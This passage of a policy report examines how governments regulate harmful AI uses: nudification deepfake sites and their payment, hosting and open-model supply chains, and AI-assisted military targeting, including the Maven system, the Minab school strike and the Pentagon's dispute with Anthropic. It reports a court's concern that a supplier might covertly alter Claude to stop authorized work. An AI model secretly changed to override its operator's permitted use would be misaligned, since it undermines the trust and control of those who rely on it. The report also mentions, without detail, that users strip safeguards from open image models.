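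Payment firms have more power over these sites than advertisers do, because few sites will operate without being paid. In August 2025, 47 American attorneys general asked the major card and payment companies to refuse business from sellers of nonconsensual deepfakes. A site that loses card payments can ask for cryptocurrency, but some customers, particularly teenagers, will then give up. Austria's Greens still accuse Visa, Mastercard and Google of profiting from these sites.

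### Hosts and lawsuits

The clearest success at a choke point came in May 2025, when MrDeepfakes, then the best-known site for sharing deepfake pornography, shut down after a service provider stopped working with it. The site has not returned under that name, but it was a large forum whose value lay in its archive and members, which are hard to rebuild. A nudification site is easier to reopen because it needs only a web page and access to a model, and its owner can have it running at a new address in an afternoon.

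Even so, these sites depend on well-known companies. Indicator, the publication for which Mantzarlis writes, examined 85 of them in July 2025 and found that 62 used hosting or content delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare. In the December check, the leading sites still relied on companies such as Cloudflare and Google. Those companies also serve millions of lawful sites, and most people would not want them to judge the content of each one. They would not have to if a court order or a regulator's list identified the banned sites.

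Lawsuits have closed some sites. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification sites that had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer accessible in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop offering the service. The case relied partly on ordinary consumer protection law, which supports a16z's view that old laws can deal with new technology. But it took most of a year, and the city first had to identify the operators.

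A seized or abandoned site can still cause harm through search results. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, who appeared in deepfake pornography or whose names were associated with it. Manipulated images of only eight were online at the time. For 26 members, search results still pointed to domains that had been taken down, so anyone who looked up their names could see that such pages had existed. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to delete every result for a domain once authorities seize it.

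It would be useful to know whether any of this reduced the total number of people using nudification services. The available counts do not suggest a large fall:

- Graphika, a company that studies online networks, counted 24 million visitors to 34 services in September 2023.
- Indicator estimated an average of 18.5 million visitors a month to 85 sites in the first half of 2025.
- Mantzarlis found more than 38 million visits to just ten sites in October 2026.

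These numbers can't be read as a trend, because one person can make several visits and each count covered a different set of sites. To measure the effect of a removal, a researcher would have to track traffic to a fixed group of sites, and to any that replaced them, before and after the removal. A regulator could commission such a study for much less than the cost of one large investigation.

### Image models on home computers

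All of these choke points depend on a company standing between the user and the model. The operator of an online service can check the request, the uploaded photograph and the finished picture, but nobody checks them when a person runs an open-weight image model at home. That person can also remove any safeguards that came with the model.

Open-weight models also help the commercial sites. At least two of the sites Mantzarlis tested send photographs to a model they label as Qwen, which Alibaba has released openly. With an open model, a site's owner does not need a contract that an AI company might cancel, and can buy computing power from any of hundreds of suppliers.

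People also alter open models to depict a particular person. In 2025 Will Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford found nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable variants of this kind. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96 percent of the variants depicted women. Many were meant for making sexual images, though not all of the downloads led to such images.

EU law treats a person who makes a targeted change to a model, such as removing a safeguard, as the supplier of a new system. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German group that studies automated decisions, had argued that developers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems. Otherwise, Köver explains, the law might discourage open research and leave the market to a few large companies.

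This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but the person who altered the model may be anonymous, and someone who alters it for private use has no duties under the AI Act. Since nobody can recall the original weights, three partial remedies remain.

Developers can filter nude images out of a model's training data. Stability AI did this for the second version of Stable Diffusion in 2022. Many users complained and kept using the first version, and the company loosened the filter within weeks. Filtering makes misuse harder but not impossible, and it works better if every developer does it. It is most clearly worthwhile for child sexual abuse material, since in 2023 Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 confirmed examples in a public dataset that developers had used to train image models.

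Governments can also regulate the websites that distribute AI models. Civitai, a popular one, banned models that depict real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Within two months, users had copied more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face, a larger site. A rule that covered every major host would at least make such models harder to find. Shultz and colleagues want the EU's ban to extend explicitly to the misuse of open-weight models.

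The remaining option is to punish the user. An EU directive requires member states to make publishing such fakes a crime by June 2027, and Britain already punishes people for creating them. But many users are children. In South Korea, which has some of the strictest laws, about four in five suspects arrested for deepfake sex crimes in 2024 were teenagers. A criminal record is a heavy punishment for a 14-year-old, and it doesn't undo the harm to the classmate in the picture. The threat of one may still deter others, especially if schools tell students about it before anyone has made an image.

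### Why lawmakers turned to the supplier

Advocates of use-based regulation usually want the law to pursue the person who misuses a tool, as a16z argued about fraud. Lawmakers tried that approach with fake nudes and decided it was not enough. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban, said victims previously had to seek a remedy after the fact, but "now we are stopping it at source."

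A ban on apps made to digitally undress people still regulates AI by its use. The duty on general image tools goes further, because it requires a company such as xAI to anticipate what users will do with its product and build in safeguards before anyone complains. This is close to regulating the model itself, though the duty covers only one kind of output.

Advocates can accept this exception without giving up their general position, because the case is unusual. The harm is done once the image spreads, so a later penalty comes too late for the victim. The users are numerous, often anonymous and often young, while only a limited number of companies supply the popular tools. A safeguard also hinders honest users little, because few of them need a realistic nude of a real person who has not agreed to it. A filter strict enough to stop fraudulent emails, by contrast, would also block many honest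 ones, because the two can look just alike.

Capable image models have been free to download for years, so safeguards on commercial tools will not stop a determined person with a good computer. But people still made more than 38 million visits in one month to ten websites that make fake nude images for them. Most of those visitors evidently prefer a service that takes a few clicks. If regulators closed the sites and kept them closed, some visitors would learn to run a model at home, but many would probably not bother.

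## Weapons and military targeting

Governments would both write the rules on military AI and have to obey them. They have accepted such limits on themselves before. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member countries, is the strongest precedent for banning a purpose instead of a substance. Its members may make and sell some of the poisons that killed soldiers in the First World War, as long as they do not keep them as weapons.

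### The general purpose criterion

Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and manufacturers use phosgene to make plastics. Armies in the First World War used both gases to kill. A treaty that banned such chemicals outright would have closed much of the world's chemical industry, while a ban on a fixed list of military poisons would have encouraged governments to develop new ones.

The negotiators avoided both problems with what lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Under this rule, toxic chemicals and their ingredients are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention," as quoted in *Fundamental Provisions* from NACWC, the Indian agency that applies the treaty. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical attack, such as testing gas masks.

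The type and quantity of a chemical must also fit its owner's stated purpose, which gives inspectors something to check besides intentions. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent for ballpoint ink that can be converted into mustard gas in one step. A few drums of it in an ink factory need no explanation, but several hundred tonnes in a factory with no customers would need one.

The treaty's rules on tear gas depend on what it is used for. The text posted by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a Swedish research center on disarmament, bars members from using riot control agents "as a method of warfare," but police may still fire the same canisters at a rioting crowd. Soldiers who see a cloud of gas can't tell whether it is deadly, and they may respond with deadly chemical weapons.

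The criterion also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. The Soviet Union secretly developed a family of nerve agents called Novichok, which were on none of the treaty's lists in 2018 when, according to Britain, Russian military intelligence used one in the English city of Salisbury. They still counted as chemical weapons under the criterion, and members added them to the lists the following year. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that drug-discovery software generated 40,000 molecules in under six hours when they set it to search for toxic ones. Some looked more lethal than VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents. The treaty already forbids making any of them as weapons.

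### Schedules, inspections and violations

The treaty's lists, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and where inspectors look. Schedule 1 covers poisons with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, and a country may hold at most one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with smaller commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, although chlorine is not on any of the schedules.

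Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments must declare plants that handle more than set amounts of certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit a selection of these plants. They can also send samples to independent laboratories, which must keep passing proficiency tests to stay on the OPCW's list (WFUNA, *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide*, 2025). Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years, and a government that demanded one would have been embarrassed if inspectors had found nothing.

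Eight countries declared chemical weapons stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes. NACWC's *Information About the Convention* lists a ten-year deadline for destroying them, with one possible extension. Russia finished in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after the extended deadline. Although destruction ran past the deadline, inspectors verified that every declared tonne was destroyed.

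The treaty has done less to stop governments determined to cheat. Syria joined in 2013, after sarin killed hundreds of people in a suburb of Damascus, and gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. By the time they reached that conclusion, members had suspended Syria's voting rights. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent that farmers use as a pesticide, against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies this. Chlorine and chloropicrin both have large civilian markets, so inspectors cannot prevent their use as weapons by counting stocks, and AI presents the same problem to a much greater degree.

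### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

Four conditions made the treaty enforceable, to the extent that it is. AI for choosing targets meets none of them well.

| Condition | Chemical weapons | AI for targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Physical stocks | Inspectors can weigh the poison and watch workers destroy it | The software is a set of files, which a military can copy and hide |
| Declared plants | Production takes equipment with known owners and customers | Training a large model takes a visible data center, but a finished model can run on ordinary servers and a small one on a drone |
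| Inspectors | Soil or blood can reveal sarin weeks after an attack | A crater does not show whether a person or a program chose the target, and the attacker holds the records |
| Weak military demand | Masks protect trained troops, and wind can blow gas back | Armies want to find targets faster than their enemies do |

The treaty's definition would be the easiest part to copy. Governments could agree that any AI system is a prohibited weapon if its owner intends it to attack people without a human decision, whatever model it runs on. But "types and quantities" would lose its meaning, because one copy of a program can control one drone or ten thousand. After the inspector had left, the owner could also install a software update that removes a drone's requirement for an operator's permission.

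Drones and missiles are physical objects, so a conventional arms control treaty could limit their numbers. Such a treaty would not cover the software that picks targets for a human to approve.

Weak demand was probably the main reason the large powers agreed to ban chemical weapons, which by the 1990s had become expensive to store and awkward to use. Those powers have been less willing to give up nuclear weapons, even though governments can monitor plutonium and enriched uranium. With AI, they would have to give up something they are already using in war.

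### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, software from the data analysis company Palantir. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, explains that Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. It supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. In March the Pentagon made it a "program of record," which gives it long-term status in the military.

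*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in the first month. In July the American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The number of targets measured the system's output, as practice scores did for the Turkish students who used a chatbot.

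### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while in other accounts at least 123 children died. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

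The Pentagon has not published its review, so most of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters about it. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which Erfan summarizes in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), published in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI for work that once took human analysts hours. O'Connor adds ignored warnings. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) specifies that the cuts affected staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. Headlines that mention only AI as the cause therefore go further than the reporting, which describes several failures.

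Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Both statements can be true, because a program given an old description of a building may work as designed and still recommend a school. Whether the software was partly at fault depends on whether it should have warned its users that the information was old.

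David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is likely, but the person could have approved the recommendation without checking it. The hardest question is whether the hours of human analysis that the software replaced would have revealed the school. Answering it would require knowing what information Maven held about the building, who reviewed the recommendation and how long they spent on it.

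The Pentagon has released none of this. An investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also relays CNN's reporting that a separate intelligence review had been delayed. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings in July. The findings were still secret on November 26.

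The secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether a strike was a war crime. An honest mistake normally isn't one, so much depends on what the people involved knew and what they failed to check. Outsiders can count the dead and identify the missile, but they need the military's records to learn what those people knew and checked.

### A supplier's terms of use

An AI supplier can forbid some uses of its products by contract. These terms are a private form of use-based regulation, and they can apply where public law does not. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, choose and attack targets without further human action. A Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite, requires senior officials to review most such weapons.

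Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

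The negotiations failed. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and labeled it a supply chain risk (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stops contractors from using it in their defense work.

The Pentagon had used two legal bases for the label, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which have so far reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She concluded that the government had punished the company for criticizing the government's views on AI. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1.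 Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized. Anthropic disagrees and is considering a further appeal, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out for now.

Katsas's concern is reasonable. An army can't depend on a tool that its maker might quietly alter during a war, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide how the country defends itself. But the Pentagon could have addressed it by choosing another supplier. Barring every defense contractor from using Claude in its Pentagon work is a much harsher measure, and it discourages other companies from asking for similar limits.

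Companies can also drop private limits whenever they like. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons a year later. Customers can also switch to another supplier. Akram-Boshar (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* that the government told a court it had used Grok for strikes on Iran. Customers don't need a supplier's cooperation to use open-weight models. In 2024 Reuters found that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on Meta's Llama, although Llama's license prohibited military use.

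A supplier may not know whether a customer is following its terms. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time of the Minab strike. When asked about it, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). It is believable that he did not know, since a military has good reason to keep its targeting records from a contractor. It also means that Anthropic could not have checked compliance with the limits it was asking for.

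It is also unclear whether those limits would have applied. If a person approved the strike, as Petraeus believes, Maven was not acting as a fully autonomous weapon. Anthropic's terms addressed a future danger and may well have allowed the strike that killed the children in Minab.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by 2026. Before a conference in Geneva in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting the negotiations.

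The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement. Campaigners, who had hoped for a new treaty, called the new mandate watered down.

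Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In the 1990s, a group of governments frustrated by that convention's weak rules on landmines negotiated a separate treaty banning them completely. More than 160 countries joined, and many destroyed their stocks. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would also risk losing members that felt threatened, though it might still make such weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

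Agreement may soon become more difficult, because a government will find it harder to give up a weapon once its soldiers depend on it. Activists say that drones able to strike without an operator have already appeared in a few conflicts, although no army has deployed them widely.

### What "meaningful human control" would require

Many governments and campaigners want the law to guarantee "meaningful human control" over weapons, a phrase the British group Article 36 popularized in 2013. People disagree about what "meaningful" adds. The American directive instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which gives commanders more discretion.

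One dispute is over when a person must make the decision to use force. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. A person switches the gun on, but nobody approves each shot. Most people accept this, since the gun fires at missiles and works near the ship. The same arrangement seems harder to accept if a commander sends a hundred drones to attack anyone in a town who appears to carry a rifle. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the others by type of target, area and duration.

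The other dispute is over how much a person must do before approving a target that a program has suggested. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that about 20 people in an American army corps using Maven could do targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people working 12-hour shifts had handled all 1,000 targets from the first day of the war on Iran, each target would have received about 14 minutes of staff time, compared with 24 hours if 2,000 people had done the work.

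The real figures are unknown, and planners had presumably prepared many of the targets before the war. Even so, the calculation shows why a rule that only requires human approval can become a formality. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing intelligence officers, reported that some officers spent about 20 seconds on each person a program had marked for bombing in Gaza. Israel's military disputed the report and said its analysts examine every target independently. The Amsterdam court found much the same weakness in the human review of Uber's dismissals of drivers.

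A stricter rule could require that reviewers see the original evidence and its date, have a minimum time for review, and be free to reject a target without giving a reason. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. They can't easily learn this if they never find out which past recommendations were wrong. Militaries object that a fixed minimum review time would be dangerous when their own troops are under fire. An exception for self-defense would answer that objection without exempting a strike on a building that planners had marked weeks earlier.

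These requirements would have little effect if a treaty covered only fully autonomous weapons. It would exclude systems like Maven, which propose targets for people to approve, even though such systems have already affected far more strikes than fully autonomous weapons have.

### Whether precise targeting spares civilians

The case for AI in targeting begins with human error. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed overwhelmed staff. Stress does not impair software, which can check every target against current maps of schools and hospitals in seconds, a step that a tired officer might skip. If software locates a target more exactly, an army can use a smaller bomb. More people would die if armies refused such tools and used older, less accurate weapons instead.

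American commanders have acted on this reasoning since Minab. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes how Palantir now emphasizes civilian protection in its sales pitch. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for civilian-protection features, so they don't get them. Lewis thinks the greater risk is that nobody checks the results afterward, whether a human or a machine made the decision.

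The best outside evidence on results so far comes from *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of early American experiments with military AI in Somalia for the casualty monitoring group Airwars. Civilian harm increased after the military introduced AI, and the investigation found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, and the number of strikes rose, so the timing alone can't show that AI caused the increase in harm.

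More strikes can cancel the benefit of precision. Suppose an army makes 1,000 strikes and kills 100 civilians. Better software halves the deaths per strike, but it also finds targets so quickly that the army makes 3,000 strikes. The army then kills 150 civilians, even though its officers can truthfully report that each strike has become safer. The extra strikes could still save lives overall by ending the war sooner, as the army might argue, but the war on Iran has not supported that argument.

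The laws of war already contain a kind of benefit test. An attack is illegal if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected direct military advantage. But the attacker makes both estimates, usually in secret. Like job applicants screened by hiring software, the civilians who bear the risk have no say, but they could lose their lives.

To judge whether AI made targeting safer, an outsider would need to know how many strikes used it, what it recommended, what the reviewers changed and whom the strikes killed. Groups such as Airwars can estimate only whom the strikes killed, using local reports and photographs. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary points out that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

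Militaries have good reasons not to publish their targeting methods, since an enemy would use them to hide. People with security clearance, such as auditors who work for Congress, could still inspect the software. They could test it on old target files that include known mistakes, including Minab, measure how often it raises a warning, and publish the error rate without revealing how the system works. An American auditor would not satisfy Iran, and no government is likely to let foreign inspectors examine its targeting software the way it lets them examine its chemical plants.

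Maven's status as a program of record is supposed to secure its long-term funding, and Congress votes on defense spending every year. Lawmakers could make some of Maven's money conditional on an independent audit and the release of the Minab findings.
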